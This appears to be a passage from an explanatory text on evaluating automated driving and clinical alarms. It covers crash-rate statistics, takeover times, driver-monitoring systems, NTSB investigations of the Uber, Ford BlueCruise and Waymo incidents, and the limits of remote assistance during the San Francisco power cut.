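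A silent trial can also show whether staff would have learned anything new from an alarm. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before staff ordered a lactate test, a common early check for sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they kept the scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. The model is therefore useful before treatment starts, but less useful before staff become concerned about the patient.

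Car companies can run driving software in the background while a person drives, without letting it control the car. The software receives the camera images and plans its own route, and engineers look for moments when its plan differed from what the driver did. This test is limited because other road users react to the human driver, not to the software's plan. If the software would have braked for a cyclist and the driver did not, engineers cannot tell from the recording whether the car behind would have stopped in time, and they have to go back to the simulator to find out.

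### Supervised use and disengagements

A silent trial cannot show how staff respond to alarms, so a hospital might next turn the alarms on in one ward. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse could check each flagged patient at the bedside before calling a doctor. They also calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though it would not make the remaining ones more accurate. Their study did not measure whether the model saves lives, which would require a comparison with wards or patients without it, as in the MASAI trial.

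On the road, the equivalent is a test driver who sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving because the software fails or the driver steps in. In the mid-2010s, California began collecting reports of companies' disengagements and the distances they drove, and people soon used them to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

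Disengagement rates are a poor way to compare companies' self-driving systems. Suppose one company has 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles of quiet suburb and another has 10 in 20,000 miles of city centre. The first company's software may be worse even though its rate is five times lower. A company could also lower its rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the testing more dangerous. Reports are more useful when they describe the circumstances of each disengagement, because engineers can then reconstruct it in a simulator and estimate whether a crash would have followed. The ITF recommends that companies state where they drove as well as how far.

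Test drivers also complicate the crash counts. Teoh and colleagues attributed a crash to the automation if the driver took over only to avoid an imminent collision. Otherwise, a company could keep crashes off its record by having the driver take over at the last moment.

### Why test miles cannot prove safety in advance

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

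(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A retinal scanner that detects disease in all 300 diseased eyes in a test may still miss 1 in 100.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to measure their death rate. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate for automated cars was no higher, a company would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

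Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because it assumes no deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5 percent chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would still have at least one death, and so fail the test, about 78 percent of the time. The rule also assumes a constant failure rate, but companies keep changing their software, and it is debatable how many of the old miles count for a new version.

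Companies can get answers sooner by counting events more common than deaths, such as crashes that deploy an airbag. This works if fewer of these crashes also mean fewer deaths, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. Most of a system's road record therefore has to build up after deployment, and assessment before then relies mainly on simulation, track tests and supervised driving.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

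Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, which was impossible in 2016. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By June 2026 the distance had reached 271.3 million miles, and Waymo reported 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death.

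An independent study by Teoh and colleagues used about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo vehicles had crashes that a person would probably report to the police at a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

These figures depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police figures for whole urban areas, excluding motorways. These choices help explain why the human injury-crash rate for San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's analysis and only 1.27 in theirs. Waymo's rate is 90 percent lower than the human rate in the first analysis and 76 percent lower in the second, so the finding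 that its cars have fewer injury crashes seems to hold, though the exact reduction is uncertain.

Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) raises another objection in its title, that the human benchmark is too low, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not make a car "safe", but defend the comparison because it reflects how people really drive. Insurance data partly address the objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 90 percent lower than for the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers is harder to build, because nobody records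 how many miles they drive.

Injury rates are harder to compare because driverless cars are often empty. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious crashes of several companies. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the crashes involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving only human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44 percent when the car had passengers. Occupancy thus accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in severity, but it cannot explain why driverless cars crash less often.

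The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to determine from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Researchers who rely on the descriptions alone may therefore blame the other driver too often.

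The comparisons of crashes per mile cover only Waymo. Most of its competitors do not publish their mileage (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The evidence on deaths is also limited. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but by the rule of three its true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, compared with 2.2 for the human drivers in the study. A fleet with the same rate as those drivers would have had about a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

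### Safety cases

Waymo uses a safety case, rather than these comparisons, to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this car can carry passengers on these streets at night without unreasonable risk", and divides it into narrower ones, such as "it stops for pedestrians in dark clothing". Each narrow claim needs evidence and a reason to think that the evidence supports it.

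An assessor can look for weak points by taking the evidence as true and asking how the claim could still be false. Here is how that might go for the claim about pedestrians:

| Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|
| No collisions in 10,000 simulated crossings | The simulated cameras never get dirty, or all the pedestrians walk at a steady pace |
| No deaths in 2 million supervised miles | The rule of three allows up to 1.5 deaths per million miles, well over 100 times the human rate |
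| Test drivers had to intervene only twice | They may have slowed down or changed route before the car got into trouble |
| All track tests passed | The company has changed the braking software since |

The assessor should also check whether separate pieces of evidence share a weakness. If engineers built the simulator from the same daytime recordings they used to train the car's software, a good result in the simulator adds little to a good result on the recordings. The assessor should ask for failed tests too, because the company seeking approval chooses what goes into the argument.

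The same method works for a sepsis alarm. Its developer might claim that patients will get treatment sooner and offer a high AUC as evidence. The claim could be false even if the AUC is accurate, because nurses who get eight false alarms for every true one may stop responding.

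## Supervising a car from the driver's seat

The driver of a Level 2 car supervises a system that is usually right, unlike a nurse faced with constant false alarms. Keeping watch is hard after hours in which nothing happens. When the car fails, the driver has to resume control within seconds, which engineers call a takeover.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 120 km/h towards a broken-down van that it has failed to detect. The driver has to:

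1. notice that something is wrong;
2. look at the road, if they were looking elsewhere;
3. understand that the van is stationary and the car isn't slowing down;
4. decide whether to brake or change lanes;
5. act, which may first mean putting down a phone and finding the pedals;
6. stabilise the car after braking or swerving.

At Level 2, the driver alone is responsible for noticing the failure. The car can't warn anyone about a van it hasn't detected. A Level 3 car is supposed to request a takeover as it approaches its limits, usually with a chime and a message. The driver then has a time budget, which is the time left before the car reaches the limit or hits something. The request means the driver doesn't have to spot the problem, but the driver may have been reading and have more to catch up on. It also helps only with problems the car recognises, so a Level 3 car that overlooked the van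 wouldn't request a takeover either.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It therefore leaves out the last step, stabilising the car. The experiments produced 520 average times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, the car covers this distance before the driver does anything:

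33.3 × 2.72 ≈ 91 metres

Hard braking at 7 m/s² would then take another 79 metres to stop the car, so the driver needs about 170 metres in all.

Many of the experiments also compared two conditions directly. The table gives the average differences, with the corresponding distance at 120 km/h.

| Condition | Change in takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +44 m |
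| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | +10 m |
| Having had the eyes closed | +1.19 s | +40 m |
| Having a longer time budget | +1.35 s | +45 m |
| Getting a request, compared with none | −0.58 s | −19 m |
| Getting a request by sound, not just a visual one | −1.41 s | −47 m |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | −33 m |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer experiments. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, but its size is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted statistically for other differences between the experiments, holding a device added only about 0.56 seconds to takeover time. Tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind had no clear effect, and neither did age.

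In the same model, drivers took over faster at Level 2 than at Level 3 (1.62 seconds compared with 2.15). This doesn't mean Level 2 is safer, because participants in a Level 2 experiment have just been told to watch the road, and a simulator session is not much like a hundredth commute on the same motorway. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most also had each participant take over several times, and the table shows how much one rehearsal helps, but a driver whose car fails once a year gets no rehearsal.

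Average reaction times are also an imperfect guide to crashes, which happen to the slowest drivers. Conditions that raised the mean tended to increase the spread too, so a higher mean is some evidence of more very slow responses. But the averages exclude participants who never reacted, and they are the ones who would have crashed.

### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Drivers who have more time to take over use more of it, because they check the mirrors and adjust their position before taking the wheel, and this usually improves the takeover. Drivers with very little time respond quickly, and in several experiments they braked or steered dangerously hard. A driver who swerves around the van after 1.5 seconds without checking the next lane may hit another car. Given ten seconds, the same driver might use four of them and could change lanes safely.

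A low average takeover time is therefore a bad target for a designer. Zhang and colleagues recommend prioritising more time for drivers, for example through longer-range sensors, over new kinds of alert. They don't name a safe time budget because their data can't show how likely a crash is. According to one earlier review they discuss, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. At 120 km/h, the car would have to recognise the problem 233 metres ahead to give 7 seconds' warning or 333 metres ahead to give 10, which is difficult for a camera at night.

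### Why attention falls as failures become rarer

A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds without harm learns that looking away is safe, which is true on almost every trip. The better the driving system, the more often experience confirms this belief. Boredom also makes drivers less attentive, even if they never touch their phones.

Observations of drivers on real roads support this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but can't make rules, reviews several in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Drivers used their devices more and looked away for longer with Level 2 automation on than when driving manually. One study of two generations of a carmaker's system found considerably more of this behaviour with the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption. In an IIHS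 survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent.

Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles, and the driver who must take over is inattentive 5 percent of the time. Over 100,000 miles, the car fails 100 times and the driver misses about 5 of the failures. An update then makes failures ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and is now inattentive 30 percent of the time. Over the same distance, the car fails 10 times and the driver misses about 3. Failures have fallen by 90 percent, but missed failures have fallen by only 40 percent. If the driver had become inattentive more than half the time, the update would have made the car more dangerous.

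Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a driver who is watching will step in. The NTSB cites an experiment in which drivers saw the hazard coming and still expected the car to handle it. This error is related to the automation bias found in doctors.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had been on the road for only about 19 minutes when the car struck Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Like the driver of a Level 2 car, the operator had to notice any failure herself.

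She was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB found that she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, at 39 mph. She responded in about a second, faster than the average driver in the experiments, but the car was only 17 metres from the point of impact when she looked up.

The software had much more time, because it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was almost 100 metres away. But its classification of her kept changing, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. An attentive driver who saw her at the same moment and took 2.72 seconds to respond would have had about 50 metres left, and could have stopped in less than half that distance. A driver might not have seen her so early in the dark, but could have reacted a good deal later and still avoided her.

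The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing cause. The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber kept both off while its software was driving, METRO Magazine reported. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The board also criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving.

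These findings are compatible because the operator could have prevented the death by watching the road, and Uber had designed an arrangement in which one person's lapse was enough to cause it.

### Keeping drivers attentive

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, as long as they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the Mach-Es braked, and the two crashes killed three people in total.

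Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control doesn't slow for a vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford chose this limit because a sign or a bridge can register as a stopped car at long range, and needless sudden braking is also dangerous. The owner's manual didn't mention the limit. The separate emergency braking system can respond at higher speeds, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to recognise a stationary car in these conditions. Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the driver and on the measures for keeping the driver attentive.

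The oldest method of monitoring a driver's attention is to measure steering torque, the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. It is inexpensive, but a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking, and a driver can defeat some systems by hanging a weight on the wheel. Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time. In a more recent road study of a system that required hands on the wheel, drivers got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

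A gaze camera measures attention more directly, though the result depends on how the engineers define attention. Ford's system issued an alert after the driver looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the navigation screen for a total of four seconds, but the system classified him as attentive because he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

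Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, has a stricter test for its top ratings. A car must alert a driver who looks away for three seconds straight, or for ten seconds in total within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that passed this test might well have issued another warning in time.

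Cameras can also misidentify what a person is looking at. The Philadelphia driver was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put someone in the same position in another Mach-E, the system recorded each look at the phone as a look through the windscreen.

Most systems escalate their warnings. BlueCruise starts with a message or a chime, adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it. Drivers react to such warnings, but the effect can be brief. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the driver put his hands on the wheel within two seconds of each of two messages telling him to. He also got alerts to watch the road 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but soon looked back at the screen each time.

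A lockout switches the automation off after repeated warnings, often for the rest of the trip. It is meant to change the habit by giving drivers a reason to avoid warnings as well as to silence them. However, a lockout can count only the lapses that the monitor detects. The Philadelphia driver got an alert 26 seconds before the crash, but the camera recorded her as watching the road for the last five seconds, so the monitor may have detected few lapses for a lockout to count.

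Some systems also give the driver something to do by sharing the steering, which makes the car hold its lane less precisely. Research cited by the NTSB found that this improves engagement, perhaps because drivers can feel that the car isn't perfect. But drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel, which removes the main attraction of a hands-free system. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*).

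The evidence favours gaze cameras with strict thresholds over steering torque alone, but it covers where drivers look and what they do with their hands, not how many crashes each method prevents.

### US investigations and rules

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require systems that detect repeated short glances away and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It also asked Ford to make these changes in new cars, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is engaged, and limit speeding; drivers could set the car's speed-limit assistance to allow 20 mph over the limit. The EU, by contrast, has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

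Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes, according to ArcaMax. Ford's first point doesn't contradict the NTSB, which criticized the system's design. The point about alcohol applies fully only to Philadelphia, where the Ford driver was impaired. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary car had been drinking, but the NTSB ruled out intoxication in the Ford driver. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

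NHTSA, which can order recalls, has been investigating BlueCruise separately. In January 2025 it raised its inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. It had three BlueCruise investigations pending in spring 2026, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight*.

Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles over Autopilot in December 2023 (CBT News). In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. An investigation opened in October 2025 covers red-light running and other traffic violations, such as changing into a lane of oncoming traffic. It involves 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report that Sina Auto reposted as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Tesla had not commented at the time, but updated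 the software that week.

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The car was reportedly using a driver assistance system (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved such systems. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the automation was at fault, and it may take a long time to find out whether the car or the driver was in control.

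Crash data for supervised systems are also much less complete than Waymo's. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026, but calculating a crash rate also requires a reliable count of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. US rules require carmakers to report serious Level 2 crashes that they know about, but don't require the cars to record whether the automation was on. NHTSA had planned to consider adding this data to crash recorders but dropped the plan in 2025.

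## Helping driverless cars from a distance

When a driverless car's software is unsure what to do, it can wait, carry on with its best guess or ask for remote assistance. Robotaxi companies use this help every day but publish little about it. Much of what outsiders know comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the motorway.

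### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane. The van may be about to move, or its driver may be unloading for ten minutes. Going by Waymo's letter, the request would run roughly like this:

1. The software detects that the situation is ambiguous. It may ask for help even when it could proceed confidently, as an extra check.
2. The car slows or stops. Its software continues to do all the driving.
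3. The car sends images and a question, such as whether the van is parked.
4. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
5. The agent looks at the images and answers, or suggests a path around the van.
6. The software compares the advice with what the sensors now detect, and follows it, delays or rejects it.
7. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

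This takes seconds on average. If the van drives off in the meantime, the car no longer needs an answer. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent replies. In one example Waymo gives of the sixth step, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

An exchange that takes seconds is too slow to prevent a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a nine-year-old girl who had crossed between stopped cars. She had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) mentions no remote agent before the impact. Afterwards, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

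### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a data link. People often call both this and remote assistance "teleoperation", but the difference is important because the car's software can still reject a remote adviser's bad advice, while a remote driver's mistakes affect the car almost directly.

The letters from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describe three different arrangements:

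| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answers questions, suggests paths | Gives advice, changes the route, nudges the car a short distance | Assesses the scene, suggests paths |
| Remote driving | No | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | No |
| Location of staff | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California | United States |
| Driving licence | US or Philippine | US, held for at least three years | Required |

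Zoox staff monitor the fleet but get involved only when a car sends a request for help, while Waymo's agents don't monitor cars between requests. Waymo also has a tool that is close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. The company told Markey in February that nobody had used it outside training.

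Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla argues that this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. That is reasonable, but Electrek (2026) reports three crashes by remote drivers. One drove a Tesla robotaxi up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026, and the third crash was in Houston. The first two happened in Austin, with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both speeds were within Tesla's speed limit for remote driving, so the limit made the crashes milder but did not prevent them. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive remotely, so outsiders can't tell whether three crashes is a lot.

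### What a delay costs

The time a signal takes to travel between the car and the person is called latency. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. In 250 milliseconds, a car covers:

- at 50 km/h: 13.9 m/s × 0.25 s ≈ 3.5 metres
- at 100 km/h: 27.8 m/s × 0.25 s ≈ 6.9 metres

A remote driver would face this delay twice, because the images have to reach the driver and the command then has to travel back. At 100 km/h, the car would travel nearly 14 metres during the two delays, plus whatever distance it covered while the driver was thinking. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it would travel a little over 2 metres during the two delays, which is still enough to hit a nearby fence.

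Latency matters much less for advice to a stationary car. The agent needs several seconds to look and answer, so another tenth of a second of delay makes little difference. The greater danger is that the scene changes during those seconds, which the car has to check for itself.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The road had no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

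The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct the incident. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

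These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027. The board has since begun investigating a similar event in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA is separately examining whether Waymo's December 2025 recall fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses.

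The car's ability to reject advice is a safeguard that works well when an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist there, because the car then has its own evidence against the suggestion. In Austin, the car had asked about something it was uncertain of, so it had little evidence to check the answer against.

The car could still have given its own doubts more weight. Suppose the software put the chance of active signals at 70 percent, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

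(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045

That is about 1 in 22, which is far too high when children may be crossing. A second "No" from another agent would reduce it to about 1 in 1,000, provided the two agents make mistakes independently, which they might not if both see the same poor image. But a second opinion would take only a few more seconds, and a car that waits unnecessarily for a school bus does little harm.

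The question could also have been clearer. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking only whether the stop arms are out would be harder to misread. Waymo could also have programmed the car to wait until the bus moved or folded its arms, whatever the agent said. This rule would have worked in Austin if the software had detected the arms, but the car's question suggests the detection was uncertain.

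Other measures would have kept the car away from the bus. Koopman notes that the Austin school district had asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were active, and that Waymo refused. He also suggests using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

### What Markey asked and what the companies answered

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives the results of his inquiry into seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Waymo was the only one with staff abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of staff had no US driving licence. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of 333 at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles. Tesla and Aurora gave no latency figures. Markey also doubted the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore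 dangerous advice, because of what happened in Austin.

Waymo withheld its request rate, calling it a trade secret and arguing that the raw count is a poor measure of how well the software drives, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. The second argument is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan, and that figure would exclude requests the cars resolved themselves. May Mobility replied that companies measure these things differently, so a comparison could mislead. Motional, which is also developing robotaxis, reported that the share of its remote interactions concerning unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show how often they need help overall.

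In its reply about staff abroad, Waymo said that latency depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance. Its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's report correctly notes that latency from the Philippines is still two-thirds higher, but the difference is only a tenth of a second, and Waymo's agents advise the cars rather than drive them. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard has established what latency is dangerous for remote advice.

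The licensing question is harder to dismiss because road rules differ between countries, and an agent who has never had to stop for an American school bus may not understand what its lights mean. Waymo says that it trains its Philippine agents in local US road rules, tests their English and leaves complex emergencies to staff in the United States. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, so that training matters a lot. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, so moving all the work to the United States wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

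Waymo also pointed to a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that the programme followed the industry's guidelines on remote assistance. The Austin event happened after the audit. Agents' error rates for each type of question would be more informative. Waymo says it measures correctness for each agent, but hasn't published the results. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

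### How many cars one agent can help

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, which is an assumption, then one agent can answer 120 an hour:

70 × 120 = 8,400 requests an hour

8,400 / 3,000 = 2.8 requests per car per hour

This may be more than enough on an ordinary day. If each car needs an answer once an hour, the agents are busy about a third of the time. But this calculation holds only if the cars need help at different times, and a power cut makes hundreds of them need it at once.

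Suppose 800 cars are in a district where every traffic light has gone out, and each has to ask an agent before it crosses a junction. The other 2,200 cars still make one request an hour each, which leaves 6,200 answers an hour for the district, or one per car every 7.7 minutes. If the junctions are two minutes apart, each car waits about 5.7 minutes at each one. The waiting cars also hold up traffic, including other robotaxis. Hiring more agents would help, but to answer every car without delay the company would need about three times as many, and most of them would have nothing to do the rest of the year.

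### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when the service was new and had not adapted them to the size of its fleet.

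Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and the company recorded 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes there, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo's staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two more. About 96 percent of the stoppages therefore ended without anyone coming to move the car.

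Even so, some stoppages had serious effects. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The same staff shortage also delayed people trying to report the problem, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

Waymo's explanation is plausible, but a lack of agents may not be the only cause. At 30 seconds each, 70 agents could answer 7,000 requests in 50 minutes, and the cars crossed those 7,000 signals over a much longer period. The requests may have come in a short burst, taken far longer than 30 seconds or required agents with a particular certificate. Stuck cars may also have sent repeated requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith suggests that companies may also lack good systems for sorting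 and assigning requests when there are too many. If one car is blocking five others, an agent should help that car first, but a system that treats each car separately won't take the blocked cars into account.

A failure of the data link could cause the same jam no matter how many agents were available. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, although Waymo has attributed the delays to the backlog. Waymo says that a car that loses contact can find a safe place to pull over by itself. Smith says that a car that instead pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably closer to Level 3 than Level 4, because it needs a person to reach a safe state.

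Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". He seems right about the individual cars, which behaved as Waymo had designed them to. But that design included a rule for when to request remote help, which made sense for one car but not for 800.

Outsiders had trouble getting basic facts. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a January hearing, Waymo declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It later supplied the number. At a city hearing in March, it apologised for its poor communication and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but wouldn't say how many people it had added. Since July 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to let emergency services reach a human operator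 within 30 seconds.

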